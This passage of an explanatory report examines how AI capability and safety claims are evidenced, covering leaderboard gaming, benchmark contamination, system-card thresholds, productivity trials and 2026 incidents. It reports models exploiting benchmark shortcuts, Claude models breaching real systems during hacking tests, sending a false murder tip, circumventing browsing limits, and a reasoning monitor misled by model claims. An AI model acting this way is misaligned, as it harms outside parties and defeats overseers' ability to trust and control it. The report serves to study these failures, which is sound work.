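Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain this way. A summary box in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20 versions. The smaller figure implies that the versions' ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. They estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

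The researchers also tried the method on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, as LMArena pointed out. But a developer allowed to keep the higher rating would still have ranked above those four models by luck. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap is less likely to be due to chance, so visitors probably did prefer one version.

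LMArena and its critics disagree more about what counts as an unfair gain than about the mathematics. With 3,000 votes per version, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 10 points above their average. If the versions also differ in how much visitors like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will score about 32 points above the average version. About 29 of those points reflect visitors' actual preference for the chosen version, and only 3 are luck. New votes after the launch will remove only the 3 points of luck, leaving a 29-point gain that a rival with a single entry had no chance to get.

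So the final rating can be nearly right for the released model and still be a poor guide to which developer builds better models. LMArena considers it good that its site helps developers find their best version. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought an earlier reply from the operators had missed the most important point, that developers could discard their low scores without publishing them. LMArena did change its rules so that, when a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the site will label the rating "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes.

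### Models prepared for the test

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. According to the data company Surge AI, Meta had tuned this version to do well there. When asked what time it was, it gave a long answer with bullet points, bold text and emojis. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on Llama 4 Maverick and got a score within 3 points of Meta's, so an accurate score on one benchmark did not guarantee that Meta had entered the same model in another.

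A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equally large sets of examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 prompts taken from the site. The copy with no Arena examples won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data hadn't made the model more knowledgeable.

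LMArena objected that an AI judge decides the ArenaHard contests, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live site. But the gain on ArenaHard was large, and developers often use ArenaHard scores separately from the live site's rankings. Large companies are also better placed to use this method because they receive more of the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

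In the extreme case, a model trains on the test questions themselves. This can happen by accident, because developers gather much of their training data from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Keeping the questions private prevents it, but as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out, outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when the next-best model could solve about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until o3 launched. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the problems was only verbal. They argue that the deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test.

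A third party later measured a lower score for o3. BusinessGhana's 2025 news report *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* concluded that the original figure was probably an upper limit. OpenAI's research chief had said at the announcement that the company used "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model could use an unusual amount of computing on each problem. That could explain the gap without cheating, and Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But customers who expected the advertised score from the product would have been disappointed, and nobody outside the two organisations could have confirmed that OpenAI kept its promise.

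Epoch AI's link with OpenAI is also a reason for some caution about its GPQA results, but these are easier to verify because the questions are public and other testers can repeat the runs.

Auditors can look for memorised questions, but no method can clear a model completely. One method is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tried this on a model they had deliberately contaminated with memorised questions, and the audit missed a substantial share of the effect. A developer could also train on reworded questions and pass. Failing an audit also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the benchmark.

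### When an agent finds a shortcut

Agentic benchmarks have a further weakness because the model can search the web, read files and run programs, and so may find a way to score without doing the intended task. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such shortcuts in the logs of 2,385 attempts on 15 benchmarks. An AI judge checked each log for whether the test had exposed a shortcut, whether the model had used it, and whether the model had received credit as a result.

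In five cases the researchers could compare the inflated score with a score for the same task without the shortcut. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Source of the undeserved credit | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grading software gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | The grading process had a loophole | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback during the task gave away too much | 0.835 |
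| Test of finding causes in data | The software listed causes before their effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The model found the paper behind the question and copied its solution | 0.447 |

Only the Frontier Science case involved leaked answers. In that case, attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. In the test of finding causes, a program had to work out from data which variables influenced which others. The software that generated the data always listed a cause before its effects, so a program could do well by assuming that earlier variables influenced later ones. That assumption raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

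These cases show how much scores can be inflated when a test fails, but not how much they are inflated on average. The researchers built the test of causes as a probe, and EdgeBench's developers had already reported the two EdgeBench cases. The judge found shortcuts in 67% of the successful Frontier Science attempts and in 24 of 36 AutoLab attempts. On every other benchmark it found them in less than 22% of attempts, even though the researchers had picked suspicious logs for several of those benchmarks. It found none in five sets of tests. Four of those five were internal test suites, and several of the researchers work for Tencent, which develops its own models.

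The AI judge was fairly reliable on Frontier Science. The researchers labelled 53 of its logs by hand. The judge caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest solutions, so the true rate of copying may be somewhat higher than reported.

A model that finds an obscure paper and applies it correctly shows a useful skill, but not the scientific reasoning the benchmark is supposed to measure. An independent rerun wouldn't correct the inflated score, because the model could take the same shortcut again. Somebody has to read the logs, and results on agentic benchmarks are also the most likely to come from the developer alone.

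### What a good score can prove

Even an accurate score from a sound test may not support the developer's claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what the developer claims, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. If a model gets every sum right, a buyer can conclude that it will work as a calculator but not that it is intelligent.

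GPQA is the guide's main example of a good benchmark that companies use to support inflated claims. A score of 85% is good evidence that a model can answer most multiple-choice questions of that type. A claim of "graduate-level reasoning" needs further evidence, for instance that the model can handle problems without answer choices, or notice when a question makes no sense.

Claims about what models can do are harder to check because many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition or none, and almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

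Claims that a model is the best on the market have a similar weakness. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, examined ten public leaderboards. It tested whether the leading model was ahead by a meaningful margin, was ahead on most tasks, and would stay ahead if one set of questions were left out. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader failed at least one of these tests. The lead often came from a few unusual sets of questions.

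If a high score on a science quiz doesn't prove that a model can reason generally, critics can't treat a low score on a puzzle as proof that it lacks that ability.

Claims hold up best when the test closely matches the claimed ability. For example, Astra successfully attacked the UK AI Security Institute's mock corporate networks, which was direct evidence for OpenAI's claim about Astra's hacking ability. A mock network still differs from a real one with people defending it, but much less than a science quiz differs from graduate-level reasoning.

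### Does AI make people work faster?

Developers also claim that AI speeds up the people who use it. This matters for safety because AI companies use evidence of such speedups to judge whether their models are starting to automate AI research. If they are, more capable models could arrive much sooner than governments expect. Benchmarks can't show whether AI saves people time, because someone using a model that writes excellent code may still lose time explaining, checking and correcting.

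METR (2026) reported on two randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' speed. In the first, from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average.

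That result applies to AI tools that are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 estimated a far larger effect. The table shows all the results as speeds, where 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast.

| Evidence | Change in time per task | 95% interval | Speed with AI |
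|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |
| Survey of 349 workers, median answer | −67% | Not applicable | 3 |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

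Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that take an hour each, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but doesn't help with the other 60. AI then saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the programmer keeps 20 of the 40 suitable tasks out of the trial, AI saves 10 of the remaining 80 hours, or 12.5%. The trial would understate the true gain by more than a third, even though the researchers measured every task in it correctly.

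Other problems make the second trial hard to interpret in either direction. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data gave only very weak evidence of how much more.

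### Asking people how much AI helps them

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would never give up AI for an experiment. METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, including programmers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

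AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value because it changes which tasks they do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart adds less value than that speedup suggests if the researcher wouldn't have thought it worth making without AI. METR considers value the better measure of how much AI speeds up research, although respondents find it harder to estimate.

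There is good reason to suspect that even the lower figures are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But the trial that found the 40-point error used much weaker tools, and nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI's effect by as much.

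AI companies have relied on smaller surveys for their safety assessments. METR notes that the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, while the card for Claude Mythos reported a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. If none of 18 respondents thinks a model could replace a colleague, as many as 15% of all staff could still think it could, at a 95% confidence level, even if the company picked the respondents at random. A poll of 130 largely solves that problem, but it doesn't help if most staff misjudge their own productivity in the same way.

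If employees overestimate how much AI helps them, a survey will make AI look closer to automating research than it is, which should make the company more careful. Developers usually benefit from the opposite error, underestimating a dangerous capability. But managers who know that staff tend to exaggerate may dismiss a high number that is right, and they can't tell from the survey alone whether it is.

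In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard AI's effect on the speed of AI research as the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capabilities. They think AI companies are best placed to measure this effect and that outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable, but they expect companies to be reluctant to share the results for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation. METR suggests that companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees who do the work, ask about value instead of speed, and survey enough people. It would also like the same survey to be run at several AI companies so that outsiders could compare the answers.

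## Do companies' safety reports support their conclusions?

To justify light safeguards, a developer has to show what its model can't do, which is harder than showing customers what it can do. In system cards, developers have usually argued that the model scored below a certain level on dangerous-capability tests, and that a model able to give an attacker serious help would have scored above it. They conclude that the model can't give that help and that light safeguards are enough.

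The argument that a model is safe because it scored low depends on the claim that a dangerous model would have scored higher. To support that claim, the developer needs to set a threshold before testing, since otherwise almost any score can pass as low, and needs a reason to think a dangerous model would reach it. Testers also need to work hard to draw out the model's capabilities, because a dangerous model will score low too if they do this badly.

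A threshold is easiest to defend when the test is easier than a real attack. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes an example from Anthropic, which used exercises in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that real systems are more complex and harder to attack repeatedly, so a model that couldn't reliably solve the exercises was unlikely to be much help in a real attack. But models soon pass easy tests, and passing one doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The developer then needs harder tests, and failing one is weaker evidence of safety because an attacker may not need that much skill.

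Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can never establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because better tools, prompts or extra training might always reveal more. They allow that tests could in principle rule out misuse by people, since testers would only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do. Testers can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if attackers steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found or deliberately score badly on a test.

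Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but governments and companies usually have to decide without proof. Repeated failures by skilled testers do make the ability less likely, by an amount that depends on how often those testers would find it if the model had it.

### Missing thresholds in the 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025. The companies had mostly published scores and a conclusion without explaining how the scores supported the conclusion. The models in those reports are now long out of date.

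| Developer and danger | Conclusion | Published evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests | The result that would have changed the conclusion |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous capability | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with people, and a dangerous score |
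| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need stronger safeguards | Many scores, often with thresholds | What the thresholds meant and which tests mattered most |
| OpenAI, hacking | Models didn't do well enough on professional-level exercises | The Deep Research model solved 70% of them | The success rate that would have been enough |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Models lacked the dangerous capability | Low scores | The thresholds |
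| Anthropic, hacking | Claude Opus 4 lacked the dangerous capability | It solved two of four network exercises and did "generally" better than an older model on three mock networks | The scores on the mock networks, and the reasoning |

OpenAI's biology result is the hardest to interpret because the model beat experts on most of the tests, which makes it look dangerous, yet OpenAI concluded that it was still below the threshold. That conclusion may have been correct. One reader of the review defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests didn't require long memory or learning on the job, so a high score was weak evidence of usefulness in practice. Answering an expert's questions is certainly easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. But if this was OpenAI's reasoning, it could have said so and named a result that would have changed its conclusion.

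Anthropic had also reported that one of its biology tests had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, the company's next system card didn't mention this and simply stated that the new models were below the threshold.

A conclusion can be right even if the report doesn't explain it, and developers have good reasons to keep the details of biological tests private. But they could publish the score they would consider dangerous without helping anyone build a weapon.

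OpenAI postponed Astra in August 2026 partly because of test results. This clearly counts against Stein-Perlman's doubt that such results had much influence on what companies did.

### Scores that depended on the tester

The review also gives three examples of how much elicitation can change a result. In the first, Anthropic and METR used the same set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why, so some of the gap between testers may come from different test conditions.

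Scores changed most on a set of hacking tests from Meta. Barnett and Thiergart report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Stein-Perlman notes that Meta had used its weak tests to rule out dangerous hacking ability. He thinks Meta's conclusion was correct, but the tests couldn't support it.

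Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. A model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 0.73). DeepMind's score may not be a simple success rate, but repetition alone can produce a rise of that size.

Repeated attempts are a fairer test for some crimes than for others. A hacker usually sees at once whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again, but someone making a pathogen may need weeks to find out that a step has failed. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, because a model that succeeds one time in ten is probably easy to improve. Such a model would pass the test about 65% of the time with ten attempts and 10% of the time with one. Allowing more attempts therefore makes a model look better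 in an advertisement but less safe in a system card.

Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" and thinks there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples therefore show how large the error can be, but not its typical size. Three chosen cases are not enough to support his broader conclusion that companies' reported scores are substantially below their models' true abilities.

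### Assuming that the danger is present

Developers have since started to rely less on low scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues describe similar decisions by several other companies that year. In 2026, Anthropic justified selling Fable 5.1 to the public by citing the safeguards around the model, not by claiming that it was harmless, and OpenAI took the same approach to Astra's hacking skills.

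This argument is better in one important way, because if a developer already assumes that a model has a dangerous skill, weak elicitation can't hide that skill and the developer gains nothing from testing badly.

But developers still use test results to rule out more extreme abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1's ability to develop new weapons. Tests of safeguards have much the same weakness as tests of ability. Even if testers fail to get round a safeguard, a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed.

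Companies have also begun to publish their reasoning at greater length. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Critics can challenge each step of a written argument, which they can't do with a list of scores.

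An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards applies only while those safeguards are on. Developers turn some of them off for hacking tests, to see what the model can do without them, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. The argument also depends on nobody stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Promises to the White House

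Outsiders know little about how well companies protect their models' weights, although protecting them was one of eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The other commitments included testing models for dangers and reporting what the models can and can't do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

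The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI didn't earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three requirements. The sixteen companies together therefore earned at most 10 of 48 possible points, or 21%.

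These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers also scored some items generously. They gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio to companies that make neither, and they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. A score of 53% means that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, not that companies kept about half of them.

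### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents can test a safety claim in ways a developer didn't plan. In September 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company later said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July break-in.

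On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had found three similar incidents in its own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access.

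Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity, but it missed some records that also involved internet access. It found a fourth incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

In September, Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

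Anthropic then built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied closely. The hacking filter on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a filter in its programming product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was a simulation. These results support Anthropic's claim that its public products are safer than the versions it tests, but the company ran the checks itself, on incidents it already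 knew about.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a paywall or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and the White House, and judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

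In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, implying that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the message until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, when they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Those records support Anthropic's claim that the impact was small, at least in this case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

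Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August, describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

The companies deserve credit for how the incidents came to light, even though the incidents reflect badly on their tests. Anthropic did much more than a company that only wanted to look safe would have done. It told Philadelphia's police about the false tip, which they might otherwise never have noticed. It kept searching after its first announcement, published evidence against its own earlier explanation, and released the record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study. It also agreed to let METR investigate for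 an initial eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff.

The companies still decide how hard to search and what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved in the October cases, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check its judgement of the harm. Outsiders also can't use the number of reported incidents to rank companies, because a company that searches 481 million records will probably find more incidents than a company that doesn't search.

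### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

States are also challenging OpenAI's safety claims in court. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits therefore don't amount to eight independent investigations.

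In their suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were planning suicide or violence. They also allege that OpenAI tested its models too little and created a false impression of safety, for instance by rating its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 and promising safety researchers more computing power than it delivered.

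The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's offer to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue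 OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

California filed its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said that OpenAI "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

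These are all allegations, and the states have reasons to put them as strongly as they can. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms the public has already suffered. None of the reported incidents comes close to showing such a threat. But a lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over internal records that readers of a system card never see, and those records may show what the company knew when it called ChatGPT safe.

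The standard argument in a system card also doesn't cover most of the harms in the October suits. Even if a test shows that a model can't help build a biological weapon, it can't show whether the model will encourage a lonely teenager's delusions. When OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe, a parent is likely to take that to mean it won't encourage such delusions, while an engineer may take it to mean that it can't help build a weapon.

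The complaints use OpenAI's admissions about the July break-in as evidence, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. Disclosing an incident can therefore hurt a company's case in court, which gives every developer a reason to look less thoroughly for incidents or publish less about them.

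## How do critics and researchers come to understate what AI can do?

Developers and outsiders can both miss some of a model's abilities if they test it carelessly. Bowman (2021), a language researcher then at New York University and later at Anthropic, named this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bowman agreed that hype was real and harmful, but argued that many researchers had reacted to it by making pessimistic claims that their evidence didn't support.

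The simplest mistake is to treat an old model's failure as evidence about current models. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The best model they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test but 39 on one version with distractions. By 2019, a newer model had scored 69 on that version, yet papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result to describe current systems.

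Readers can also mistake an argument about definitions for a prediction about performance. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the link between language and the world outside it. But by that definition, a program could translate perfectly without learning any meaning, so the argument doesn't predict how well it will translate. Later papers cited the argument as though it had shown that particular models fail at particular tasks.

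Arguments from principle are still common. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because a program can rely on what it learned only if new situations follow the same statistical pattern as its training data, and human life never settles into such a pattern. Even if they are right, this doesn't show which tasks a model will fail at. They themselves call language models very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

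Some tests make models look bad by design. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher builds a new test from the 50 it got wrong. The model will score about zero on that test, and similar models will probably do badly too. Researchers build such tests because they are useful for finding weaknesses. But Bowman found papers that cited the low scores as measures of general ability without mentioning how the researchers had chosen the questions.

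Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test was designed to trick the model. Bowman asks for this only for failures, because developers try to keep a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures.

### How old is the evidence?

Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median lag was two years.

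Three much larger studies appeared in 2026. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined publications from many fields that compared or tested language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) did the same for medicine. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how much less capable the tested models were than the best public model of the time, using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores.

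| Study | Papers measured | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | 10 | Median age of the model at publication | Nearly 3 years |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 | Median age of the newest model tested, at publication | 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025, 531 in 2026 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | Mean age of the newest model named, at publication | About 4 months in early 2023, 18 months by mid-2026 |
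| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Median distance behind the best public model when tested | 10.45 index points |

The lag is shorter than in Bowman's small sample, but developers now replace models much faster. Among the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model, 97% came out after that successor.

The gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025. It depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Under every assumption the two researchers tried, though, the typical paper tested a model behind the best one, and the gap grew from year to year.

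Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. In Gabashvili's sample, the newest model in a typical journal article was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, typically covered models that were 218 days old.

Randomised trials, the most trusted evidence in medicine, were especially out of date. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of the research, because trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But that comparison rests on only 22 trials, and it treats a trial as having chosen an outdated model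 even if the developer stopped updating that model family after the trial began. Slow research may therefore explain more of the lag than Bin Tareaf and colleagues allow.

An old result misleads people mainly when the conclusion doesn't name the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Many papers also leave out settings that greatly affect performance. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Journalists and officials can leave out these details even when they cite a carefully reported result. For instance, people still quote METR's finding that AI slowed programmers in early 2025, although METR has since reported that newer tools probably speed them up.

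None of this shows that critics deliberately pick weak models. Papers with negative conclusions tested models about as close to the best available as papers with positive ones did. The 0.29-point difference favoured the negative papers but could easily be due to chance. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests with better models, so they can't say how many of the negative conclusions would change.

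### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers can understate what even a current model can do if they conclude too much from a narrow test. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a team at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team gave them four kinds of puzzle and gradually increased the difficulty.

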